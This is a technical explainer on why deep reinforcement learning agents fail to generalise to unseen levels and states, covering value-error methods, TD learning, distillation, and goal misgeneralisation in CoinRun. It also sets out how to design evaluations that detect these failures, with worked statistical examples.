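Raileanu and Fergus keep value errors out of the policy network. Their method, DAAC, has a separate critic, and the policy network's second output predicts the advantage of the action the agent took. In the Ninja example, standing still delays the goal by one step, so its advantage is (0.999 − 1) times the value, which is −0.0098 in the black level and −0.0095 in the blue one. The values differ by 0.25, but the advantages differ by only 0.00025. The relative difference is about 2.6% in both cases, but training minimises the squared error, which depends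 on the absolute difference. Learning how long each level is therefore reduces the policy network's loss far less than it would if the network predicted values.

A second version, IDAAC, also trains a small network to predict which of two screens from an episode came first, using only the policy network's features. It trains the policy network to produce features that make this prediction impossible, which should remove information about how many steps are left.

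Each method was trained on 200 levels of every ProcGen game for 25 million steps. The scores below are percentages of PPO's score on the same type of level, averaged over games and ten runs. UCB-DrAC, the best earlier method on new levels, trains on altered images.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 119 | 140 |
| PPG | 145 | 152 |
| DAAC | 131 | 162 |
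| IDAAC | 132 | 164 |

DAAC and IDAAC did best on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus write that the two methods also beat all the others on the training levels, but PPG scores higher there in their table. The difference between DAAC and IDAAC is well within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 6), so most of the improvement came from separating the networks and predicting the advantage.

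The averages hide large differences between games. Each cell below gives the raw score on training levels, then on new levels.

| Game | PPO | PPG | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 6.9, 5.6 | 10.2, 2.8 | 10.2, 8.3 |
| Ninja | 7.3, 5.9 | 8.9, 6.6 | 8.9, 6.8 |
| Maze | 9.1, 5.5 | 9.0, 5.1 | 6.4, 5.6 |
| StarPilot | 29.0, 24.9 | 49.6, 47.2 | 38.6, 37.0 |

In Climber, PPG and IDAAC did equally well on the training levels, but PPG's score fell by almost three quarters on new ones. This would be expected if value errors had filled the policy's features with details of the training levels. IDAAC hardly improved on PPG in Ninja, the game Raileanu and Fergus use to explain the problem, and did clearly worse than PPG in StarPilot. In Maze, IDAAC had a much smaller generalisation gap than PPO, but almost entirely because it did worse in training.

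In two further experiments, results on new levels were worse when the method predicted the value instead of the advantage, and when it predicted the advantage in a single network that was still trained on the critic's errors. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical explanation for why the advantage works better.

### What separation changes

Later results make the advantage target look less important. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO with separate policy and value networks on 200 levels per game. It beat the shared-network version on both training and new levels, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. Adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found that separate networks alone failed, but they used different code and trained for 100 million steps, compared with 25 million in Garcin and colleagues' runs.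 Neither paper explains the disagreement. Raileanu and Fergus relied on the earlier finding and did not test separate networks alone in their ablations, so their experiments can't show how much of DAAC's improvement separation alone would have achieved.

Garcin and colleagues also measured what information the features contained at the end of training. The table shows how much each kind of information changed, relative to the shared network's features, when they separated PPO's networks.

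| Information in the features | Policy | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one screen to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two screens are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

As the assembly line example would suggest, the critic's features came to identify the level more often, and the policy's features less often. The 37% rise in value information in the policy's features is surprising, because the policy network was not trained to predict values.

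The explanation seems to be that the critic still affects the policy through the advantage estimates, which influence the agent's actions and therefore the states it visits. With separate networks, the agent saw screens that carried more information about value. The policy's features captured about 90% of that information, about the same share as before, so the network had not become better at extracting it. Separate networks therefore limit the critic's influence but don't remove it. Garcin and colleagues found that the critic's influence on data collection generally hurt performance.

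Their measurements also suggest that value training does not always harm a policy. PPG, which trains the policy's features to predict value, scored better than PPO with separate networks, even though PPG's features captured more of the available information about the level (76% compared with 52%). The amount of data explains much of this. When the auxiliary phase used small batches, extra value training added information about the level without improving the score. With large and varied batches, it did improve the score, presumably because features that predict value across many levels are also useful in new ones.

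A critic can also memorise its training data within the levels it trains on. In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Moon, Lee and Song measured *stiffness*, the interference measure of Bengio and colleagues rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. In four ProcGen games, the critic's stiffness fell as the number of training levels rose towards 200. With a fixed number of steps, more levels means less data for each one.

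Moon and colleagues tried two ways of keeping the value estimates small: a penalty on large estimates and a discount factor of 0.995 instead of 0.999. Both improved average scores on training and new levels. The lower discount factor probably helped because nearer rewards are easier to predict. It can't have helped by hiding the length of levels, since in the Ninja example it would widen the difference between the two values from 0.25 to 1.08.

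With both changes, though, the value estimates stopped rising too early in training. Moon and colleagues therefore suggest using a single shared network and updating the critic less often but with more data. The estimates then start too low and catch up with the true values later. As with PPG's single-network version, the benefit comes from controlling when value errors change the features.

### Why temporal-difference learning encourages memorising

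Lyle and colleagues attribute the loss of overlap under temporal-difference learning to the order in which the method learns different parts of the value function.

Take an agent that alternates between two states, A and B, and earns 1 each time it leaves A. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 5.26 and B is worth 4.74. One can split these values into their average, 5.00, and the amount by which each differs from it, 0.26. When both estimates start at 0 and learning is smooth, the error in each part shrinks in proportion to

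$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}$$

where λ is 1 for the average, which is the same in both states, and −1 for the difference, which changes sign at every step. The difference is therefore learned 19 times as fast as the average. In Monte Carlo learning, both shrink in proportion to e^(−t).

| Estimates at t = 1 | A | B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference learning | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2.8 |
| Monte Carlo learning | 3.33 | 2.99 | 1.1 |
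| True values | 5.26 | 4.74 | 1.1 |

Early in training, temporal-difference learning thus trains the network to give neighbouring states very different values, even though their true values are close. A network can do this only if its features distinguish the states. Those features remain when the estimates later become smoother, so an update in one state then has little effect on the others. In larger environments, the same formula applies to each pattern of values across the states (each eigenvector of the transition matrix, with eigenvalue λ). Patterns that vary sharply from one state to the next are learned first.

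Lyle and colleagues tested this prediction by measuring the update rank, which is the number of singular values of the update matrix that are larger than a tenth of the largest. If the singular values were 10, 4, 0.9 and 0.2, the update rank would be 2. They trained deep Q-networks on Atari games. In games with frequent rewards, the rank had risen considerably after 5 million frames, and the trained networks generalised less between states than networks with random parameters. In agents that received no reward, whose targets had no sharp differences to fit, the rank stayed low.

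As on ProcGen, the rank is only indirect evidence about new states. Less overlap can also make value learning more stable. In a small numerical example with γ = 0.99, Lyle and colleagues found that temporal-difference learning diverged when the overlap was broad, but Monte Carlo learning did not.

### Copying the finished policy into a new network

If early targets leave lasting traces in the features, one can train a new network without using those targets. In *policy distillation*, a newly initialised "student" learns to reproduce the action probabilities of the finished "teacher" in states the teacher visited. The student needs no rewards or value estimates, and its targets don't change during training.

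Lyle and colleagues used the PPO agents from their ProcGen measurements as teachers. The student's generalisation gap was no larger than the teacher's, and often smaller. Scores on new levels rose clearly in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. The student learned only from data the teacher had collected, so it didn't benefit from seeing new levels.

An experiment in four Atari games compared students trained to copy a teacher's actions with students trained to copy its Q values. The students that copied actions matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the games. They also changed their choice of action less often than the teacher did when noise was added to the screen or two screens were blended. Copying Q values reduced these changes too, but by less. A student trained on advantages had the lowest update rank of all the value-based students and still scored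 well, which supports the argument that advantages vary less than values.

Distillation changes several things at once: the network starts afresh, the targets stay fixed, and value errors disappear. Lyle and colleagues credit both the fixed targets and the absence of temporal-difference updates, but their experiments don't separate the two. Distillation also can't correct a mistake that the teacher makes consistently. If the teacher goes east everywhere in the six-cell maze, the student will learn to do the same and will also fail in N.

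### When the highest estimate is too high

Memorising makes a critic's value estimates too high or too low in new states. Choosing the highest of several estimates adds an upward bias. For example, suppose a state has ten actions that are all truly worth 0, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 1.54 too high on average.

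Q-learning then uses that highest estimate as part of the target for the previous state. If the same thing happens at every step, the bias b in the target satisfies

$$b = \gamma\,(b + 1.54)$$

With γ = 0.99, b is about 152, even though each estimate's error averages zero. This is close to a worst case. b would be smaller if errors were shared between actions, because the highest estimate would exceed the others by less. It would also be smaller if some actions were clearly better than others, as they are in practice.

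A bias that is the same everywhere doesn't change the agent's choices, but this bias grows with the number of poorly known actions. With two actions instead of ten, the highest estimate is only 0.56 too high. An agent choosing between two equally good states therefore tends to prefer the one with more untested actions.

A common remedy is to train two estimates separately and use one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. If their errors are independent, the error in the chosen action's value is 0 on average in this example. But two networks trained on the same episodes will share some of their errors, so some bias remains.

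An agent that keeps collecting episodes eventually corrects an inflated estimate, because it tries the action and sees a lower return, but an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes never corrects it. Suppose the records for a state contain one action worth 5 and another worth 4, both estimated correctly. The critic estimates a third action, absent from the records, at 7, but it is worth 1. The agent chooses the third action, and each update spreads the value of 7 to earlier states.

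Methods that learn from fixed data therefore limit how much the value estimates for untried actions can affect the policy. They either allow only actions that resemble those in the records or lower the estimates for other actions during training. In the example, subtracting 3 from the untried action's estimate reduces it to 4, and the agent correctly chooses the action worth 5. But if the untried action is really worth 7, the agent now misses it and loses the generalisation to untried actions that the critic was supposed to provide.

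These methods also don't guarantee good behaviour in states that the records don't contain. Suppose a policy picks a suitable action 99% of the time in recorded states, and every mistake takes it to a state outside the records. It will then stay within the recorded states for an entire 100-step run only 37% of the time. In the other 63% of runs, its success depends on how the policy generalises, and a more accurate critic for the recorded states wouldn't change that.

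When such an agent does badly, it helps to check three possible causes. If the critic ranks actions wrongly in recorded states, its value estimates need to improve. If the critic ranks them correctly but the policy picks something else, the problem is the method that trains the policy from the critic. If both are right in recorded states and the agent still fails, the problem is probably in the states it reaches when it acts by itself. Collecting records from a wider range of states may then help more than improving the critic.

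### Positions that Go programs misjudge

Even a program that plays better than any human can have large value errors in unusual states. Go programs such as KataGo learn mostly by playing against themselves. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, and a search through possible continuations refines the estimate. These programs misjudge some positions in which their own stones form a closed ring around a group of enemy stones, and can treat the ring as safe until it's too late to save it.

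Self-play presumably produces few games in which such a ring is captured, so few updates correct the estimate. More search does not necessarily help. If the capture is twenty moves away and the search looks ten moves ahead, the value network's estimate may be wrong in the same way at the end of every line the search examines.

Average results against ordinary opponents are a poor way to detect errors like this. If the program misjudges one position in a million, an ordinary opponent will rarely reach one, but an opponent who knows how to steer the game there can do so repeatedly. Adding known examples to the training data corrects those positions and others whose updates overlap with them, but it doesn't guarantee that the program will judge other kinds of positions correctly if nobody has looked for them yet.

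### Why many language-model methods do without a critic

In reinforcement learning for language models, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). On a maths problem, the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A critic must then estimate the chance that the model will correctly finish a half-written solution to a problem the critic may never have seen, and this can be almost as hard as solving the problem.

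Many recent methods replace the critic's estimate with a *group average*, which is the average reward of several answers the model writes to the same prompt. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The average comes from the current model's attempts at the same problem, so it doesn't have to generalise from other problems. It also removes the need to train a second large network.

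But a group average gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a solution contains nine good steps and then an arithmetic slip, the update makes all ten steps less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem the model solves 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups.

A program can restart a language model from any point in a text, so it can estimate the value at individual steps without training a critic. The model writes several continuations from that point, and the share that ends in a correct answer is the estimate. The estimate is noisy, with a typical error of about 0.17 for nine continuations and a true value of 0.5, but it is right on average even for text that the model has never produced before. The extra continuations slow training, and the method requires returning the environment to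 an exact earlier state, which is easy for text and usually impossible for a robot.

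## Testing a policy in unseen states

Testers must first decide which kind of unseen state they want to test. To test states off the policy's usual trajectories, they start the agent somewhere in a training level that it would not have reached by itself. To test unseen levels, they set some levels aside before training. To test new goals, they withhold certain pairs of start and goal from the training data but keep each start and each goal in other pairs.

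It also helps to state what differs between training and test. Korkmaz defines a generalisation test as running a finished policy while changing its observations, the environment's transitions, the rewards or the policy's own actions. Red walls change the observations, and a slippery floor changes the transitions. If the test contains several kinds of change, each needs its own score. *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (2016) trained agents on 1,000 random mazes, then tested them separately on 1,000 new mazes of the same sizes and 1,000 larger mazes.

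The test levels must not influence training. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) ran a separate program that repeatedly copied the latest network and played the test levels with it, but never sent updates back.

Test scores can still be biased upward if people use them to choose settings or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network). Suppose ten checkpoints would each solve 60% of all possible new mazes, and each is tested on its own random 100. Luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the highest of the ten scores will average about 67.5%. The same bias affects the highest of ten value estimates. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, warn about it in Atari research, where many papers reported the best score reached during training. Choosing the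 checkpoint on a separate validation set, then running it once on the test levels, avoids this bias.

A test needs more than one trained agent, because the same algorithm produces different policies from different random seeds. For MiniHack, a collection of small game-like tasks, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) recommends reporting the median over at least five training runs.

The training and test scores should be reported together with the score of a random policy. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level. On other levels they often did worse than random play, which readers could not have known from the test score alone.

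### How early tests missed memorisation

Three studies from 2017 and 2018 explain much of this procedure. Their networks were small by today's standards, so their scores are out of date, but the studies exposed testing mistakes that are still easy to make.

In Atari games, the same actions from the same start nearly always produce the same game. Machado and colleagues exploited this with the Brute, an algorithm that does not generalise from one screen to another, but stores every sequence of actions it has tried and mostly replays the best one. They then repeated the experiment with sticky actions, which gave each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of the one the algorithm chose.

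| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |

In the normal versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as a deep Q-network. Sticky actions ruined the Brute's scores in all three games but barely affected the Q-network's, so Machado and colleagues proposed making them a standard part of Atari research.

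Sticky actions expose an agent that replays a fixed sequence, but an agent can also memorise what to do in each position of a level. Zhang and colleagues tested for this in mazes containing objects with positive and negative rewards, where the maximum score was 2.1. In some training runs, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with a probability of 50% and kept the result fixed for that maze. The agent then could not predict an object's reward from its appearance, so it could score well only by memorising each maze. The test mazes kept the normal rewards. The table gives averages over the three best agents with convolutional networks.

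| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: test | Flipped rewards: training | Flipped rewards: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The agents almost perfectly memorised a thousand mazes with arbitrary rewards. With normal rewards, every agent scored perfectly in training, whether or not it had learned anything general.

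Zhang and colleagues then checked whether sticky actions or random starting positions would reveal which agents had memorised the training mazes. They added each to those mazes after training, and agents that failed on new mazes still scored well. A repeated step moves the agent only about one cell, and it is still in a maze it has memorised. Adding randomness to the training levels therefore can't replace testing on held-out levels.

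The type of network also affected test scores. With 1,000 normal mazes, fully connected networks matched convolutional ones in training but scored 1.6 in the test, while the convolutional ones scored 2.0. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere on the screen, so what it learns about an object in one place carries over to others.

### States that play cannot produce

Witty and colleagues used only one game, Amidar, and built their own version so that they could edit positions directly. To get states off the agent's usual trajectories, they let a person or a different agent play the first 100 to 900 steps, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions. To create unreachable states, they made one type of change before play began: removing up to four enemies, moving one enemy along its path, adding a line segment, filling in up to four segments, or starting the player in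 a different place.

The agent performed worst with filled segments and new starting places. It mostly stood still, and the episode often ended before it had crossed a single segment. In the unaltered game, its value estimates were sometimes slightly too high and sometimes slightly too low. In the off-trajectory and unreachable states, they were always too high, and the conditions with the largest overestimates also had the lowest rewards.

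A low score might simply mean that the altered game is harder. To check, Witty and colleagues trained new agents in each altered version. The new agents reached 77% of the normal score with filled segments and 90% with new starting places, so high scores were possible there. With enemies removed, the new agent reached only 14%, which makes the original agent's result in that version hard to interpret.

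More varied experience helped most. When the agent began every training episode with 50 random actions, its reward nearly doubled in games taken over from a person and in all the unreachable states. Training until the score stopped rising made the agent generalise slightly worse than stopping earlier did. These results all come from one game, and people chose the alterations.

### What evaluations do now

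Recent evaluations usually separate training tasks from test tasks, repeat the training, and report intervals. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes a typical design for robot policies. On one of its two benchmarks, the test covers 25 unseen tasks, with 32 episodes per task and three training runs. A separate evaluation after training covers both training and unseen tasks.

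The intervals usually come from a *stratified bootstrap*, which *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains step by step. A program draws training runs at random, with replacement, separately for each task, and recalculates the overall score. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Because every repetition uses the same tasks, the interval reflects chance differences between training runs but not the researchers' choice of tasks. The robot evaluation has 2,400 episodes on that benchmark, but it provides a sample of only 25 tasks for estimating how the policies would do on further tasks.

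Repeated attempts raise the same problem for language-model agents. In *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026), agents trained on 209 tasks from the benchmark MedAgentBench and made four attempts at each of 61 test tasks. At a success rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if all 244 attempts were independent, and about 12 if the four attempts at each task always had the same outcome. The actual margin lies between the two, and can be estimated by resampling whole tasks instead of single attempts.

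Atari researchers have also used tests other than sticky actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) edited the games' memory to create more than 200 variations, most of them meant to be easier than the originals. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still.

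To confirm that the variations were easier, they had more than 120 people practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then play both versions. People did better on the variation in 13 of 15 games. The agents did worse on most of the variations, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from pixels, lost more than half its score in 10 games. The human results show that the agents didn't do worse simply because the variations were harder. But comparing people with agents isn't a fair test of learning methods, since a person already knows what a stationary car is and each agent had only ever played one game.

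### Telling the failures apart

A success rate doesn't show why an agent failed. Three measurements narrow down the cause if the tester makes them all in the same unseen states. Otherwise, one result may look better than another only because its states were easier.

The first measure is how often the policy's action is right. In a maze, a search program can list the best moves from every cell, and any of them counts as right. In a simulator without such a program, one can estimate the best action by restarting from the state, trying each action and continuing with the strongest available policy. The policy's score should be compared with that of random choice, which will be right fairly often if several moves tie for best.

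The second is how well the critic ranks states. The tester runs the policy several times from each of two states and checks whether the critic gave the higher estimate to the one with the higher average return. Guessing would be right for about half the pairs. Both states should come from the same level, because otherwise a critic could do well by telling easy levels from hard ones. An error shared by all the estimates doesn't affect the ranking, so the tester should also report the average error. If the policy fails from every state, all the returns are equal and the states can't be ranked.

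An easier way to check the critic is to measure its temporal-difference error on transitions kept out of training. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* that a high error on these transitions was the main cause of poor performance in simulated control tasks with limited data. But a low error can mislead when rewards are rare. In the six-cell maze, a critic that outputs 0 everywhere has no error on any step except those into X and T.

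The third measurement is which of two possible targets the agent reaches when they are apart, although they were always together in training. It detects goal misgeneralisation.

The table assumes that the agent does well in its training levels. If it doesn't, the problem is training itself.

| Right actions | Ranking by the critic | Outcome with targets apart | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| often | good | intended target | no failure under the tested conditions |
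| often | poor | intended target | the critic has not generalised, but the policy has |
| seldom | good | often neither | the policy has not generalised, but the critic has |
| seldom | poor | often neither | both have memorised, or the agent can't observe something it needs |
| often with targets together, seldom with them apart | good with targets together, poor with them apart | other target | the policy has learned the wrong target |

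The second pattern does no harm if the policy acts alone, but it matters if training continues with that critic or the finished agent uses the critic to plan. In the fourth pattern, training on more levels should help an agent that has memorised its training levels, but an agent that lacks a fact it needs requires different observations or a memory.

*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes a way to find the step where a particular run went wrong, which these measurements don't identify. The method applies to families of tasks that differ in a regular way, such as a car whose start and goal both shift one unit to the left in each new task. A network learns a *certificate* from successful demonstrations of a few tasks. The certificate gives each state a number, which should fall at every step towards the goal,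 stay at or above zero in safe states and be negative in unsafe ones. When a new agent attempts an unseen task, every step that breaks these conditions counts as a violation.

Agents with fewer violations solved more of the test tasks, and each violation shows where the agent may have gone wrong. But the method's guarantee covers only the demonstrations. In an unseen task, the certificate has to generalise too, and a violation may come from an error in the certificate rather than the agent. The method also needs demonstrations and a deterministic environment.

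### An invented example with 100 mazes

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent trains on 500 mazes, each with a green sign above the exit. After training, it runs one episode in each of 100 training mazes and 100 held-out mazes from the same generator. It solves 94 of the training mazes and 60 of the held-out mazes. A random policy solves 8 of the held-out mazes.

If p is the success rate and n the number of mazes, the 95% interval is roughly

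$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.60 \pm 0.096$$

The agent would probably solve between 50% and 70% of all the mazes the generator can produce. The generalisation gap is 34 points, give or take 11, so it is clearly real. If a second agent solved 65 of another 100 mazes, its lead would be 5 points, give or take 13, which is too small to show that it is better. Halving the width of the first interval would take 400 mazes. Playing ten episodes in each of ten mazes would give a less precise estimate than playing one episode in each of 100. If repeated episodes in the same maze always had the same outcome, the interval from ten mazes would extend 30 points either side.

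The interval applies only to this one trained agent. Suppose five training runs solve 60, 48, 71, 55 and 66 of the same 100 mazes. Their average is also 60, but the interval for the algorithm's average on these mazes is about 11 points either side. Treating the 500 episodes as independent would give 4 points, which is far too narrow.

To find out why the first agent fails, the tester picks five random cells in each held-out maze. The policy chooses a correct move in 64% of these cells, compared with 95% in the training mazes, while random moves are correct 35% of the time. The critic ranks 86% of the pairs correctly. The tester then moves the green sign to a dead end in all 100 mazes. The agent reaches the exit first in 57, the sign first in 5 and neither in 38.

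This is the third pattern in the table, where the critic seems to have generalised better than the policy. If that's right, the agent should do better when it ignores its policy and moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest critic value. The tester tries this in the original 100 mazes, and the agent solves 81. It solves 24 mazes that it failed before and fails 3 that it solved before, so the improvement is 21 percentage points, give or take 9. Using the same mazes both times makes this interval narrower than it would be with two separate sets.

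The tester could now train the policy to copy the critic's preferred steps in a larger set of mazes. Because the tester used the 100 held-out mazes to choose this remedy, they are now validation mazes, and the final score must come from new ones.

### Changes that no held-out level contains

Suppose the improved agent solves all of 100 new mazes. Its failure rate on mazes from this generator could still be as high as 3%, because an agent with that failure rate has about a 5% chance of solving 100 in a row. Testing on 10,000 mazes would lower this limit, but would provide no evidence about mazes with slippery floors, or mazes where the sign and the exit are apart, if the generator never makes them. The tester learned what the agent does when the sign and the exit are apart only by thinking to move the sign.

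A policy's success rate can differ greatly between test sets. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a suction gripper that picked up 98% of basic objects but only 58% of objects chosen to be difficult. A held-out set of basic objects, however large, would have given a figure near 98%.

Testers can add changes they expect in use, but they can't cover every combination. Ten features with two settings each give 1,024 kinds of maze. Changing one feature at a time needs only ten altered versions and shows which change causes a failure, but it misses failures that occur only when two changes are combined. A published set of variations also becomes less informative as people develop agents with it, a risk Blüml and colleagues acknowledge for their own set. A test score is therefore much more useful with a list of what varied between the training and test levels and what stayed the same.

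## Finding out whether the policy learned the intended cue

Moving the green sign away from the exit shows whether an agent follows the sign or the exit. If two such cues always appear together in training, the designers may have designed the levels that way, or the agent may have caused the overlap by always acting in the same way.

### How a fixed route replaces memory

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) use *policy confounding* to mean a false correlation that the agent's own policy creates. Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze, a corridor two cells high that leads to a green goal and a purple goal. At the start the agent sees a green or purple signal, which never appears again. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal of that colour, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its own position and can remember what it saw earlier.

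Early in training the agent wanders, and it can only tell which goal to choose by remembering the signal. Later it settles into a routine of moving up immediately after a green signal or down immediately after a purple one, then going straight along that row. From then on, the signal's colour can be inferred from the agent's row.

Suppose the agent takes the matching row with probability p. It earns 1 at the goal if it remembers the signal, but an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if it relies only on its row.

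| p | Goal reward, remembering the signal | Goal reward, reading the row | Gain from remembering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The more reliably the agent follows its routes, the less it gains from remembering the signal. At p = 1, no reward depends on the signal after the first step, so other updates can erase it from the policy.

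The test adds a patch of ice in the middle that slides the agent into the other row. An agent that remembers the signal still earns 1 at the goal, while one that relies on its row loses 1 every time. Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents without the ice and regularly tested them with it. The test return rose early in training, then fell once the agents had committed to their routes.

Their definition compares arriving somewhere with being put there. If Φ(s) is the part of the state that the network uses, the policy π confounds it when, for some state and action,

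$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or when the same mismatch holds for what happens next. The left-hand side is the reward when the agent gets there by following its policy. The right-hand side allows every state that looks the same to the network, including those the policy never visits. If Φ(s) is the agent's position, entering the green goal is always worth +1 on the left, but +1 or −1 on the right, depending on the signal.

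The problem doesn't require memory. In Diversion, another of their mazes, the agent sees its column and row at every step. Its best route stays in the top row, so it can ignore its row until a diversion sign forces it down to the bottom one. A lookup table would not have this problem, because it cannot ignore a variable.

### Widening the agent's experience

Deep Q-networks kept performing optimally in the altered versions of all three mazes that Suau and colleagues tried, long after PPO had begun to fail. PPO learns only from the current policy's episodes, whereas a deep Q-network also learns from a store of older ones. The two methods differ in other ways as well, so comparing deep Q-networks with different store sizes shows the store's effect more clearly. In the Frozen T-Maze, a network that stored 100,000 past steps did well on the ice. One that stored 10,000 got worse over time, because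 its store soon contained little except the usual routes. Making the agent with the smaller store act at random in 10% of its steps also prevented this decline.

For PPO, replacing 20% of the actions with random ones prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze. It wasn't enough in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must pick up a key near the start before it opens a door at the far end. There the agent learns that being near the door means having the key, and fails when an episode starts near the door. Random moves seldom take the agent to the door without the key, so they produce few examples that contradict what it learned. More noise would produce more of these examples, but too much changes which route is best. Next to a cliff, for instance, an agent that sometimes moves at random should keep away from the edge.

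### Why subtracting the average can break a habit

Most policy gradient methods multiply each update by the advantage instead of the raw action value Q, mainly to reduce noise. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, argues that this also counteracts policy confounding. His version of Key2Door shows the agent whether it has the key, but a network could still ignore that and use only the location. A critic that does so must give location 6, next to the door, a single value averaged over visits with and without the key. The advantage then works out as

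$$A_\Phi(s,a) = \big(1 - P(s,a\,|\,\Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde Q\big)$$

where P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state and action occur among all those the critic can't tell apart, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. The more common a pair of state and action, the smaller its advantage.

Suau calculated these numbers for policies that choose the best action with different probabilities. The table shows the numbers for moving right at location 6, which opens the door if the agent has the key and earns nothing if it doesn't.

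| Chance of the best action | With key: Q | With key: advantage | Without key: Q | Without key: advantage | Visits without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 | 16.8% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 | below 0.1% |

In the last row, training on Q pushes the agent at full strength towards moving right on every ordinary visit, and a failed attempt without the key has no effect because its Q is 0. Training on advantages gives the agent almost no push on ordinary visits, but one failed attempt discourages moving right about as strongly as 170 ordinary visits encourage it.

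With infinitely many samples, the two updates would be equal, because subtracting a state's average value doesn't change the expected gradient. The argument is about finite batches, which may not include the rare visits. Larger batches should therefore help an agent trained on Q. They did in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

In experiments with PPO and REINFORCE on the same three mazes, agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and altered versions, while agents trained on Q did badly in the altered ones. Suau also flipped the signal in the network's input to see how much the action probabilities changed. After 100,000 steps in the Frozen T-Maze, the agent trained on Q responded to the signal only at the start of the maze, while the agent trained on advantages responded to it everywhere. But the agent trained on advantages had also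 kept using a variety of routes, so part of its success may come from broader experience rather than from the weighting of individual updates.

The earlier PPO agents had also used advantages, but still failed. Suau's explanation is that most PPO programs *normalise* the advantages in each batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If a batch contained only visits to location 6 with the key, under the policy in the last row, normalising would turn the advantage of 0.006 into 0.33. When he switched normalisation off, the agents coped with the altered mazes. This change is easy to try, but the evidence comes from three small mazes built to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger environments.

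### A coin that was always on the right

An environment's designers can also introduce an unintended cue. In the original CoinRun, the game used earlier to count how many levels an agent needs, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Training on 100,000 levels didn't prevent this, because going right led to the coin in every one.

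The success rate alone can miss this failure, since a coin in a random place is often on the agent's path. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did run past coins, and its small lead could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

A cleaner control is to make the coin invisible. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the moved coin. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than would be expected if they ignored it completely, so the coin may have had a weak influence on them.

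Varying the coin's position only slightly during training was enough to correct the behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often, and randomising it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of every level. Their agents found coins anywhere, including in the first four fifths, where none had appeared during training.

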